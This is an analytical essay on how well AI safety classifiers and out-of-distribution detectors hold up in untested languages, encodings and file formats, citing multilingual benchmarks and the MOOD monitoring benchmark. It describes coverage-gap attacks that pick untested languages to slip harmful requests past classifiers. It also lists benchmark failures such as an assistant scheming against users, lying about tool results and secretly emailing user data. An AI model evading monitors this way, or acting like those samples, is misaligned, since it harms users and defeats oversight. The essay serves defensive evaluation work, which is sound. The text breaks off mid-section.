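*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers in ten African languages, including Zulu. Doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals in six African countries first wrote questions meant to provoke harmful answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a short list of rules for a chatbot, and other models wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one. Google Translate then put the rules and conversations into the African languages. The table gives the F1 scores, with the African results averaged over all ten languages.

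| Classifier | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
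| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Since the conversations come in pairs, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 67, so most of the scores in the last column are poor. DeepSeek-3.1, a general model, did best of the 15 models tested, and its score fell from 98.4 to 80.6. Newer models may well do better.

The results give no simple way to tell which classifiers to trust. Qwen3Guard lost nothing on PolyGuardPrompts but lost 22 points here. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse than the smaller one when the rules were also in an African language, but closed most of that gap when the rules were in English. DynaGuard did better with translated rules, so an operator who writes its own rules should test whether to translate them.

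### Losses that appear as false alarms

A single score can't show whether a classifier has started to miss harmful messages or to flag harmless ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports the two errors separately. These are the results for the smaller of its two classifiers, which has 0.8 billion parameters:

| Language group | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
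| European languages and Hebrew | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Languages in Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Languages of India and Nepal | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The classifier rarely missed harmful prompts in any group, but it flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones in the last two groups. The larger, 4-billion-parameter version still flagged 61 and 53 per cent of them. The developers had trained both versions on labelled examples from every group in the table, so training on a language doesn't guarantee usable accuracy in it.

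The group names may also be too broad. The overall averages the developers report are consistent with the India and Nepal group containing only Hindi and the Southeast Asian group only Thai, as in PolyGuardPrompts. The classifier was also trained on Zulu, but there are no results for any African language.

If the Hindi rates held in live traffic and 20 of 1,000 messages were harmful, the classifier would flag about 19 of the 20, along with 671 of the 980 harmless messages. Fewer than 3 per cent of the flagged messages would be harmful, which is little more than the 2 per cent rate among all messages. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, because test sets like this one include harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous. The same classifier flagged 22.1 per cent of the harmless English prompts in this test set, but only 4.3 per cent of harmless prompts on seven English test sets.

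Hindi isn't inherently this difficult to classify. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports training a separate classifier for each of ten Indian languages. Their accuracy on users' prompts ranged from 83.6 per cent in Tamil to 85.1 per cent in Marathi. Accuracy in Hindi was 84.2 per cent, compared with 86.4 per cent in English.

HaloGuard's developers partly blame the two weak groups' results on a low share of harmful examples in those groups' training data. But they report that harmful examples made up 28.7 per cent of the data for Indian languages and only 26.7 per cent for European ones, where the classifier did best. An earlier version had a clearer fault. The developers had translated only harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

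#### A supported language

False alarms can rise even in a language the vendor supports. Perspective, for example, gives German text high toxicity scores. *Toxic Bias* finds that a site relying on those scores would moderate, on average, four times as many tweets and users as it would if the same text were translated into English. The bias held across topics and data sources.

Suppose a site tests Perspective in English, picks a threshold that removes 1 per cent of comments, and applies it to its German pages. The same threshold might remove 4 per cent of comments there, even though the German commenters are no ruder.

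This kind of loss may be easy to repair. If Perspective still ranks rude German comments above polite ones but scores all of them too high, a higher threshold for German fixes most of the problem. If it ranks the comments less accurately, changing the threshold won't fix that. Telling the two cases apart requires labelled German comments. The same applies to HaloGuard in Hindi, where a stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but might also let through many more harmful prompts.

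### When English is the weaker language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found many exceptions to the expected steady drop in accuracy as languages get rarer. They studied whether chatbots refuse harmful requests and didn't test a separate classifier. Their results therefore apply directly to the chatbot's own refusals, which an operator may rely on when passing messages through to it, but only indirectly to the classifier in front of it.

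The researchers tested 315 prompts, each in ten languages, on 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They gave every version of a prompt to each configuration ten times, which produced about 1.9 million responses. A configuration is a model with particular settings for how random its answers are, so the same model can appear more than once among the 61. GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe.

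A plain failure rate mixes several causes. A chatbot might fail on a Swahili prompt because it is careless in every language, because the request is hard to recognise as harmful, because it handles Swahili badly, or because something goes wrong with that prompt in Swahili. The researchers separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their model has four main parts:

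- θ, how reliably the chatbot gives safe responses in general
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes prompts overall
- τ, how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other parts predict

In simplified form, the probability of a safe response is σ(θ − β − γ − τ), where σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If θ is 2 and β is 1, the probability in English is σ(1), or 73 per cent. If γ and τ are both 0.5 for the Swahili version, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50 per cent. The full model also allows for chatbots that are unusually strong or weak in one language, and for prompts that distinguish safe chatbots from unsafe ones better than others do.

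The same difficulty could count towards either γ or τ, so the researchers used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as a reference and held τ close to zero for them.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the chatbot was more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages, those with little text online. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0 per cent of prompts in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Misunderstood prompts, which could lead to useless answers that the judge counted as safe, probably don't explain the lower rate in Bengali. A check found that only 2.2 per cent of Grok's responses showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point.

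On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but they included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations. The pattern therefore isn't limited to one test set, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts. The researchers have no explanation for the pattern.

Chatbots were also less consistent in rare languages, sometimes refusing a prompt and sometimes answering it. After allowing for the overall effect of the language, 44 per cent of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34 per cent were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 per cent in the other seven languages.

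Classifiers can also do better outside English. ShieldAgent, one of the agent guards that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested, had a false alarm rate about 4 to 8 percentage points lower in each of the five other languages than in English. An operator therefore can't assume that a classifier will do worse in a language such as Zulu, or know how much worse.

### The trouble with translated tests

Most of these measurements rely on machine translation, which can make a classifier look worse or better than it is.

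A system can look less accurate than it is if translation removes the harm from a test prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 of the translated prompts, in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, although the test set's creators had presented it as natively translated. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A system that treats the translated prompt as harmless is right, but the test counts this as a failure.

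Bad translation explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, so it isn't the main reason some prompts are harder in some languages. It did produce some of the most extreme cases. Even a perfect translation can carry over a foreign situation, such as a request involving the FBI. The native speakers judged that 12 of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ referred to something foreign to their culture or no longer seemed threatening in that culture.

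Errors in the English original also carry over into every translation. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 English prompts, it judged 45 harmless or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

Machine-translated test data can also overstate a classifier's accuracy. Bansal and Mishra used machine translation for both training and testing, so their classifier may have learned to handle translated Hausa better than Hausa written by people. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected test set about culturally specific harms, the larger version of their classifier scored only 57 and the smaller one 69. Several other classifiers also did poorly on it, so the subject matter may explain part of the drop.

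Filtering out bad translations creates a different bias. Abdullahi and colleagues kept a conversation only if both it and its rules scored above 70 per cent on an automatic check. They kept 318 of 344 Zulu items but only 39 of 144 in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. They dropped Tumbuka, another Malawian language, because its average score was close to zero. This filtering is most likely to remove the languages that machines translate worst, which are probably also among those that classifiers handle worst.

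Automated checks on translations can fail in rare languages. A language model used to confirm that HaloGuard's translated requests were still harmful rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that were accurate according to other checks, including a manual review. The check was switched off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

#### Tests written directly in each language

Writing test prompts in each language instead of translating them helps, but it makes the results harder to compare. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models write prompts directly in 13 languages and varieties, based on local rules for AI. The largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 85 on PolyGuardPrompts, but it caught only 44 per cent of the simplest harmful prompts in BabelSafe and 4 per cent of those that the models had reworded to sound like professional or official enquiries.

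Much of that drop probably has little to do with language. BabelSafe includes English, and many of its rules come from AI regulations that ordinary classifiers never learned. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each prompt, caught 94 per cent of the simple prompts and 72 per cent of the reworded ones. To separate the effect of language from that of the rules, a test would need to use the same rules and disguise its prompts to the same degree in every language.

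The prompts also came from models, so the Turkish ones may differ from what people write. Native speakers checked a sample in each language and agreed with the labels about 82 per cent of the time.

### Code, encodings and file formats

Few published measurements of accuracy cover inputs outside human languages. HaloGuard's developers applied Base64, other encodings and wrappers such as JSON (a common data format) to about 210,000 training examples, but they don't report the classifier's error rate on each kind. The language model that checked the quality of their training data skipped encoded examples because it couldn't decode them. AWS gives no error rates for any programming language either. I know of no study that compares a safety classifier's recall and false-alarm rate between Python and COBOL, or between PNG and TIFF versions of the same picture.

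This is odd, because some of these tests would be easy to run. Encoding a labelled English message in Base64 doesn't change its meaning, so the label stays correct. An operator could encode its whole English test set in seconds and compare the classifier's results on the two versions. Converting a photograph to another format is just as easy, although compression might blur small text.

These tests would measure recall better than false alarms. To estimate false alarms, the operator would need harmless examples from real use, because most Base64 that honest users paste into a chatbot is part of something else, such as an error log or an email attachment, and doesn't look like an encoded greeting. Code is even harder to test, because a program translated from Python into COBOL may not resemble anything a COBOL programmer would write, just as translated Zulu may not resemble what a Zulu speaker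 would write.

### What would settle the disagreement

For each kind of input, researchers would need matched sets of harmful and harmless examples written by people who use that kind of input. For Zulu, native speakers would write from a short brief rather than translate an English sentence. The brief might ask for a threat to a former partner, then for a harmless message with much of the same vocabulary, such as an angry complaint about the same person. Writers in English and other languages would get the same brief, and other native speakers would label the results without knowing what the writers intended.

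The sets would also have to be fairly large. Researchers need about 200 harmful examples in each language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a drop in recall from 90 to 80 per cent. Fifty languages would require 10,000 harmful examples and perhaps as many harmless ones.

Zhang and colleagues call for a test set of this kind and say that none yet exists. The closest they describe is LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages. Native speakers wrote only a fraction of its prompts, however, and those have no counterparts in the other languages. Prompts in different languages will never match exactly, because a Zulu writer may produce a subtler threat than an English writer given the same brief. A statistical model like Zhang and colleagues' could correct for some of this difference if enough examples were equally hard in both languages.

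## Whether a system can tell that an input is outside coverage

An operator can pass Zulu messages through without identifying them, but any other response, such as blocking, holding or escalating them, needs a trigger, a check that separates out-of-coverage inputs from the rest. If the trigger misses a Zulu message, the system handles it like an English one, whatever the operator's policy. The trigger can also fire on English messages, and then people writing in a well-tested language get the refusals and delays too.

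Even a trigger that rarely fires by mistake can produce many false flags, because most traffic is in coverage. Suppose 10,000 of a million messages are out of coverage, and a trigger flags 98 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of the in-coverage messages. It flags 9,800 messages correctly and 9,900 by mistake, so about half of its flags are wrong.

### Language labels and file types

The simplest trigger for text is a language identifier, a small program that predicts a text's language. Many identifiers count short letter sequences, such as "hl", which is common in Zulu and rare in English. A full paragraph contains hundreds of such clues.

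A short message may contain too little text to identify its language. "Hamba" means "go" in both Zulu and Xhosa, so that word alone doesn't show which language the writer is using. Confusing the two does no harm if the classifier has been tested in neither, because the message is outside coverage either way. Labeling a Zulu message as English is much worse if the classifier has been tested in English, because the system then relies on a verdict of unknown accuracy. An operator choosing a language identifier should therefore measure how often it labels untested languages as tested ones, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

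A language identifier can return only the labels it has learned, so one with no label for Tumbuka may label Tumbuka text as Nyanja, another Malawian language. If the operator has tested Nyanja, the system will treat the Tumbuka message as in coverage. Returning "unknown" when the identifier's confidence is low catches some of these messages, but not those mislabeled with high confidence.

Writing a language in a different script removes the easiest clue to which language it is. Hindi's usual script, Devanagari, has its own range of Unicode characters, so a program can recognize the script from a single letter. In Latin letters, someone who wants to cook pumpkin might type "mujhe kaddu banana hai", where "banana" looks like an English word but means "to make". Spellings also vary between writers, and a language identifier whose Hindi training data was all in Devanagari may well guess another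 language.

Many language identifiers return one label for the whole message, which hides any second language in it. The label can also hide dialect, since "Arabic" covers both Moroccan and Gulf speech. An identifier may miss transliteration, dialect and switching between languages, all of which *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists among the things that can change how a model behaves.

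File types are easier to identify, though the first few bytes aren't always enough. Every PNG starts with the same eight bytes. A TIFF also starts with a recognisable code, but several cameras' raw photo formats build on TIFF and start with the same code. A modern Word document is a ZIP archive, so it starts like other ZIP archives. The system has to look further into these files to tell them apart.

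A parser can check whether code follows a language's rules, but the same code may be valid in several languages. For example, `print("hello")` is valid in Python, Ruby, Lua and R. People also paste fragments, such as ten lines from the middle of a COBOL payroll routine. A strict COBOL parser will reject those lines because they aren't a complete program.

All these checks look for kinds of input that somebody thought to list. They are a sensible place to start, because an operator can usually list kinds such as Zulu text and COBOL code in advance. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to catch the kinds that nobody listed.

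### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how much an input differs from its reference examples. The operator chooses a threshold, such as the score that only 1 per cent of familiar messages exceed.

#### Confidence and perplexity

One early method uses the classifier's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) treats a low value for the classifier's highest class probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input. A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of animal might give "cat" a probability of 0.97 for a photo of a cat, but give no animal more than 0.4 for a photo of a truck.

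A low highest probability is a less reliable sign of unfamiliar input when a classifier has only two classes. A two-class safety classifier's highest probability can't fall below 0.5, and an ambiguous English message may get 0.55 even though English is familiar. A Zulu message can get 0.99 for "safe" from a classifier that can't process Zulu.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model reads the text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

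exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

The perplexity is 5 if every token had a probability of one in five, and 1,000 if each had a probability of one in a thousand.

The averaging can hide a short, strange passage. Suppose 95 of a message's 100 tokens have a probability of one in five and the other 5 have a probability of one in a thousand. The perplexity is only about 6.5, so a brief Zulu threat at the end of an English page might not raise the page's perplexity to the threshold. Perplexity also depends on what the language model was trained on. A model pretrained on a lot of Zulu will assign Zulu text low perplexity, whether or not anyone has tested the safety classifier in Zulu.

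#### Mahalanobis distance

A neural network turns a message into a long list of numbers, its internal activations. Messages that the network treats alike get similar lists. A Mahalanobis detector calculates the average list, μ, for the reference messages and a table of numbers, Σ, that records how much each number varies and which ones rise and fall together. The distance of a new message *x* from the reference data is

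*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Σ⁻¹ divides by the usual variation, so a departure counts for more in a direction where the reference messages hardly differ.

Suppose the network produces only two numbers per message. Both average 0 and have a variance of 1, and they usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. For a message with the numbers *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

*D*² = (*a*² − 1.8*ab* + *b*²) / 0.19.

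Messages at (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both about 2.8 from the average in a straight line. When the distance accounts for the usual pattern, the first message is about 2.1 from the average because it follows the pattern, and the second is about 8.9 away because it breaks it.

This adjustment can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. A randomly chosen toxic text was further from the safe average than a randomly chosen safe text 73% of the time with ordinary distance (an AUROC of 0.73) and 94% of the time with Mahalanobis distance (0.94). Chance would give 50%.

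However, Mahalanobis distance did much worse in the wider tests. It scored between 0.62 and 0.73 on six sets of toxic or hateful text, and only 0.27 on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. A score that far below 0.5 means the method usually rated the harmful instructions as more typical than the harmless comparison texts. A plainly worded request for help with a crime can resemble ordinary requests, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for a safety classifier.

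#### Nearest neighbours

An average can mislead when the reference messages form separate groups. Suppose the English examples cluster around (−5, 0) and the French ones around (5, 0). Their combined average is near (0, 0), where there are no examples. A Welsh message there would have a Mahalanobis distance of almost zero from the average.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this by measuring the distance to the closest reference example, or to the tenth closest to limit the effect of one odd example. The Welsh message is about 5 away from either group, so it looks unfamiliar. But the result depends on the network that produced the numbers. If the network places an English sentence and its Zulu translation close together, as a good multilingual model should, the detector may not detect the change of language.

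The same technique can search for messages close to known attacks. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) reports that this carried over well between languages for standard jailbreak prompts, with AUROC scores of up to 0.99. On more varied harmful prompts, the scores fell to between 0.60 and 0.70.

### MOOD

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detectors can help a safety classifier with problems it has never seen. Existing classifiers have trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one. The researchers therefore trained their own classifiers on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Their benchmark, MOOD, then tests the classifiers on seven kinds of failure that they left out of the training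 data:

- jailbreaks, including requests written in a cipher
- lying about tools, such as telling a user that a playlist exists after the attempt to create it failed
- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data to someone else
- insecure code
- scheming, in which the assistant plans to harm the user without getting caught
- extreme flattery
- controlling advice that pushes the user into harmful behaviour

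A language model checked samples of the training data for each kind. It flagged at most 7.8 per cent as matches, and usually far fewer. The researchers attributed most of these matches to the model's mistakes.

For each monitor, they set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of familiar, safe conversations exceeded. To combine a classifier with a detector, they multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added it to the classifier's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using any unfamiliar examples.

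These are the results for a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. The last column adds both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

| Test set | Recall, classifier alone | Recall with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
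| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Average of all eight sets | 38.8% | 45.7% |

The classifier caught nine in ten familiar failures but, on average, fewer than one in three unfamiliar ones. The detectors made up some of the difference, mostly on jailbreaks and scheming, but barely helped on the three sets that involve tools or code. Only a few tokens in the tool conversations were surprising, and perplexity probably failed there because it averages over all tokens.

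Combining five classifiers didn't help. Feng and colleagues took the highest of the five scores, hoping that the classifiers would score unfamiliar conversations differently, but average recall over all eight sets was only 37.1 per cent. The scores were so similar that the five behaved much like a single classifier.

The gain from detectors also depended on the model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7 per cent over the eight sets, slightly more than the 36.0 per cent of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier without detectors. Adding both detectors to Gemma 2 27B raised average recall only from 40.4 to 40.8 per cent, though adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0 per cent. The researchers suspect they trained the 27B model with unsuitable settings.

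Training on more kinds of failure improved recall more than adding the detectors did. When the researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on six of the seven unfamiliar sets and tested it on the remaining one, recall averaged about 52 per cent over the seven tests, compared with 39 per cent for the original classifier with both detectors. Some of this gain came from similarities between sets, since training on one kind of deception about tools helps the classifier detect the other. Recall on insecure code remained very low, at 2 per cent.

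#### Harmless Swahili

The seven sets vary the kind of failure but not the language. The researchers also machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs.

| Monitor | Average recall on all eight unsafe sets | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
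| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 harmless Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Feng and colleagues count the flagged Swahili conversations as false alarms, because nothing in them was unsafe. But for an operator who has never tested the classifier in Swahili, flagging 98.4 per cent of the Swahili conversations is close to a perfect result, because a trigger for blocking or escalating needs to detect inputs unlike its reference data. Perplexity would have been a poor trigger, probably because Gemma's pretraining data included a good deal of Swahili.

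The classifier's 0 per cent does not measure how well it works in Swahili, because MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations. A classifier that labelled everything in Swahili safe would get the same result.

Flagging none of the 500 Swahili conversations may even be a bad sign. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of safe English conversations, a classifier that treated Swahili like English would flag about 5 of the 500 on average and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of flagging none. The classifier may therefore score Swahili as safer in general, in which case it would also miss harmful conversations that it would catch in English. Only a test set of harmful Swahili conversations can confirm this.

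#### What twenty examples change

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data cut the share it flagged from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent. The researchers present this as an easy way to remove false alarms once a developer has checked that the unfamiliar inputs are harmless.

A few examples can have this effect because the formula divides by the variation in the reference data. If the numbers for 10,000 English messages have a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction, a Swahili message 10 units away in that direction has a distance of 100. Adding 20 similar Swahili messages to the reference data increases the standard deviation to about 0.46, which reduces the distance to about 22.

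Adding the 20 examples changes only which inputs the detector flags as unfamiliar. Nobody has measured how many harmful Swahili conversations the classifier catches, and the operator has now switched off the warning that Swahili conversations are outside coverage. Before the change, the system could have sent nearly all of them to a moderator. Now it would let most of them through based on the output of a classifier that may not work in Swahili at all.

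An operator who uses a detector to enforce validated coverage should therefore add a language to the reference data only after testing the classifier in it. For this purpose, the reference data should be the classifier's test examples, not its training data, which may include untested languages.

### Trust The Typical

Ganguly and colleagues use unfamiliarity directly to detect harm. Their system, T3, trains only on harmless text to learn what ordinary requests look like, then flags anything that differs. It therefore doesn't depend on a list of known attacks.

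T3 converts each message into numbers with three embedding models. For each model, it draws a ball around every reference message, just large enough to reach that message's *k*th-nearest neighbour. It checks whether any of these balls contain a new message and how many do. It then draws a ball around the new message, sized by its distance to the other new messages, and checks whether any reference messages fall inside and how many do. The four measurements from each of the three models give 12 numbers per message. T3 learns the usual pattern of these numbers for harmless text and scores how far each new message departs from it.

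On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, one version of T3 flagged 2 per cent of the harmless examples when set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful ones. DuoGuard, a specialised safety classifier, flagged 75 per cent of the harmless examples at the same recall.

Much of this accuracy depends on the other messages in the test. When the researchers kept only the two measurements that use balls around reference messages, T3 flagged 21 to 35 per cent of harmless messages at 95 per cent recall, compared with less than 2 per cent for the full system. The other two measurements depend on which messages are tested together. T3 might therefore do better or worse in a live service, which receives a very different mixture of messages from a benchmark.

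#### The missing harmless Hindi

Ganguly and colleagues report that a model trained only on safe English text works in more than 14 languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, one version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages, including Hindi, Korean and Turkish. On XSafety, another multilingual set, the better version scored about 0.95 in each of nine languages.

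An AUROC compares harmful texts with harmless ones, so the language of the harmless texts matters. The harmful Hindi prompts came from RTP-LX, but all the harmless prompts in the multilingual tests came from OASST2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The appendix gives the number of prompts as 30,000 and mentions no language filter, although the main text describes the training data as English.

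The comparison contained almost no harmless text in some of the languages, with or without a filter. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* lists 135,174 messages in its main release, of which 64,513 are in English, 72 in Dutch, 37 in Turkish, 24 in Korean and none in Hindi. A random sample of 30,000 messages would include about eight in Turkish.

A detector that measured only how rare a message's language is in OASST2 would therefore rank every toxic Hindi prompt above every harmless prompt, scoring 1.0 in Hindi without recognising any toxicity. It would do almost as well in Korean, Turkish and Dutch. If the researchers kept only English prompts, a detector that flagged all non-English text would score 1.0 in all 13 other languages.

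T3 must be doing more than this, because it also scored 0.98 in English, where rarity of language can't help. Some of that score may reflect a difference in style, since the toxic and harmless prompts came from different collections. On paired chatbot answers from a single collection, T3 and every other method the researchers tried did no better than chance. They attribute this to the "safe" half of that collection, which contains a lot of profanity. On another benchmark, which supplied both the harmful prompts and the harmless ones T3 trained on, T3 scored 0.93, so differences between collections don't explain all its success.

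The tests on specialised subjects have the same weakness as the ones on languages. T3 scored more than 0.99 on harmful prompts about code, but the harmless prompts came from collections of general requests, so it is unclear how often T3 would flag a harmless question about code.

The Swahili inputs in MOOD are all harmless, and the Hindi inputs used to test T3 are all harmful. An operator needs both kinds in the same language. Without harmless Hindi, a high score could mean that T3 recognises toxic Hindi or that it flags all Hindi. If it flags all Hindi, T3 would still be useful for triggering escalation, but using it as a filter would block Hindi speakers.

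### Limits on learning from familiar examples

A better detector might solve some of these problems, but there are mathematical limits to what any detector can learn from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their 2022 proofs in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They asked whether one method could learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input, with its error rate approaching the best achievable as it received more familiar examples.

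A system can't tell that an input is outside coverage if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a detector is trained only on English, and a few English messages consist of a single word, such as "Pumpkins", that is also a valid Base64 string. At one company, all the unfamiliar inputs are short Base64 strings of this kind, so the best rule is to flag them, despite a few false alarms. At another company, all the unfamiliar inputs are in Zulu, so the best rule is to let "Pumpkins" through. Both companies' detectors learn from the same English examples, so no method can find the right rule for both, however many of those examples it uses.

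*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that a detector can still fail if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For example, a detector trained on English messages has only a finite set of examples. A new message that differs from all of them could be a kind of English the detector hasn't seen or something else entirely, and the examples are consistent with both.

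Detection becomes possible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least some known distance apart. A nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed radius can then accept everything within that distance of a reference example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because every unfamiliar input lies further away, and its false alarms become rarer as it receives more reference examples. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data often have properties like this one.

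In MOOD, the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all of the Swahili inputs, so Swahili was probably far from the English reference data. Hindi written in Latin letters and mixed with English words may be much closer. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and recommend designing different algorithms for different situations.

The proofs apply to detectors trained without any unfamiliar examples. But an operator worried about Zulu can get Zulu text and train a language identifier on it, even if nobody has labelled the text as harmful or harmless. Collecting unlabelled examples of every known language and format takes much less work than testing the classifier on each one. The proven limits matter most for kinds of input that nobody has anticipated, such as a newly invented cipher.

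### What would settle the matter

Researchers could settle much of this using languages that already have good labelled examples. They would train a classifier and a detector on data that excludes one language, say Hausa, then test both on harmful and harmless Hausa messages. Repeating this for about 20 languages would show, for each language, the shares of harmful and of harmless messages that the detector flags, as well as the classifier's recall and false-alarm rate without the detector.

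If the detector flagged 98 per cent of the harmful Hausa messages, it would be recognising harm if it flagged only 5 per cent of the harmless ones, but responding to the language if it flagged 98 per cent of those too. We can't tell from the published results for Swahili and Hindi which of these the detector is doing in those languages.

The figures would also show whether unfamiliarity predicts mistakes. Suppose the detector flagged nearly everything in both Hausa and Icelandic, but the classifier lost 40 points of recall in Hausa and 2 in Icelandic. An operator who blocked whatever the detector flagged would turn Icelandic speakers away for almost no benefit. If the detector's scores were consistently higher in languages where the classifier made more errors, the operator could use them to decide which untested languages to restrict first.

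The test should include single words, Latin-script Hindi, English with one Zulu sentence in it, and fragments of code, because these messages defeat simple triggers. It should also compare each detector with an ordinary language identifier and a file-type check. If an identifier detects Zulu just as reliably, an OOD detector is worth adding only for what the identifier misses. To measure that, researchers would need kinds of input that neither tool's developers had planned for, ideally chosen by someone else after both tools were finished.

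## What changes when someone chooses the input on purpose

Most people who write to a chatbot in Zulu aren't thinking about the classifier. In a coverage-gap attack, someone who wants a harmful answer picks a kind of input because the classifier hasn't been tested on it, hoping the classifier will miss the harm but the chatbot will still understand the request. Such attacks have worked. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who keep altering explicit images to get them past detectors.

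### The harm rate can move

Suppose a service gets 1,000 Zulu messages a month, 20 of them harmful, and the classifier catches half of the harmful ones. People learn that the filter is weak in Zulu and send 200 more harmful messages the next month than before. The harm rate rises from 2 to about 18 per cent, and the number of misses rises from 10 to 110. An operator who decided to let Zulu messages through based on the previous month's sample is now relying on an outdated harm rate.

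If the operator responds by blocking Zulu, attackers can switch to another untested language, while Zulu speakers keep getting refusals. Blocking one language at a time is therefore a poor defence. Accepting only a list of tested input types and refusing everything else works better, provided the system can recognise those types.

Averages also become less useful. Imagine a classifier with a recall of 85 per cent in 19 untested languages and 10 per cent in a twentieth. Its average recall is about 81 per cent, which is a fair forecast if harmful messages arrive equally often in all 20 languages. But someone who tries all 20 will soon settle on the language where recall is 10 per cent.

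Testing a classifier in a language doesn't protect it from someone searching for harmful messages it misses in that language. A recall of 90 per cent in English means that one in ten harmful test messages got through, and anyone who finds such a message can send it repeatedly. The measured rate describes messages like those in the test set, which nobody chose for their ability to get past the classifier.

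### Detectors meet inputs that someone has selected

An experiment by Goldwasser and colleagues shows how much accidental and deliberate novelty can differ. They trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters and built two test sets in which half the examples were ordinary letters. The other half were capitals in the first set and, in the second, thousands of nearly identical copies of letters that a classifier had already misclassified.

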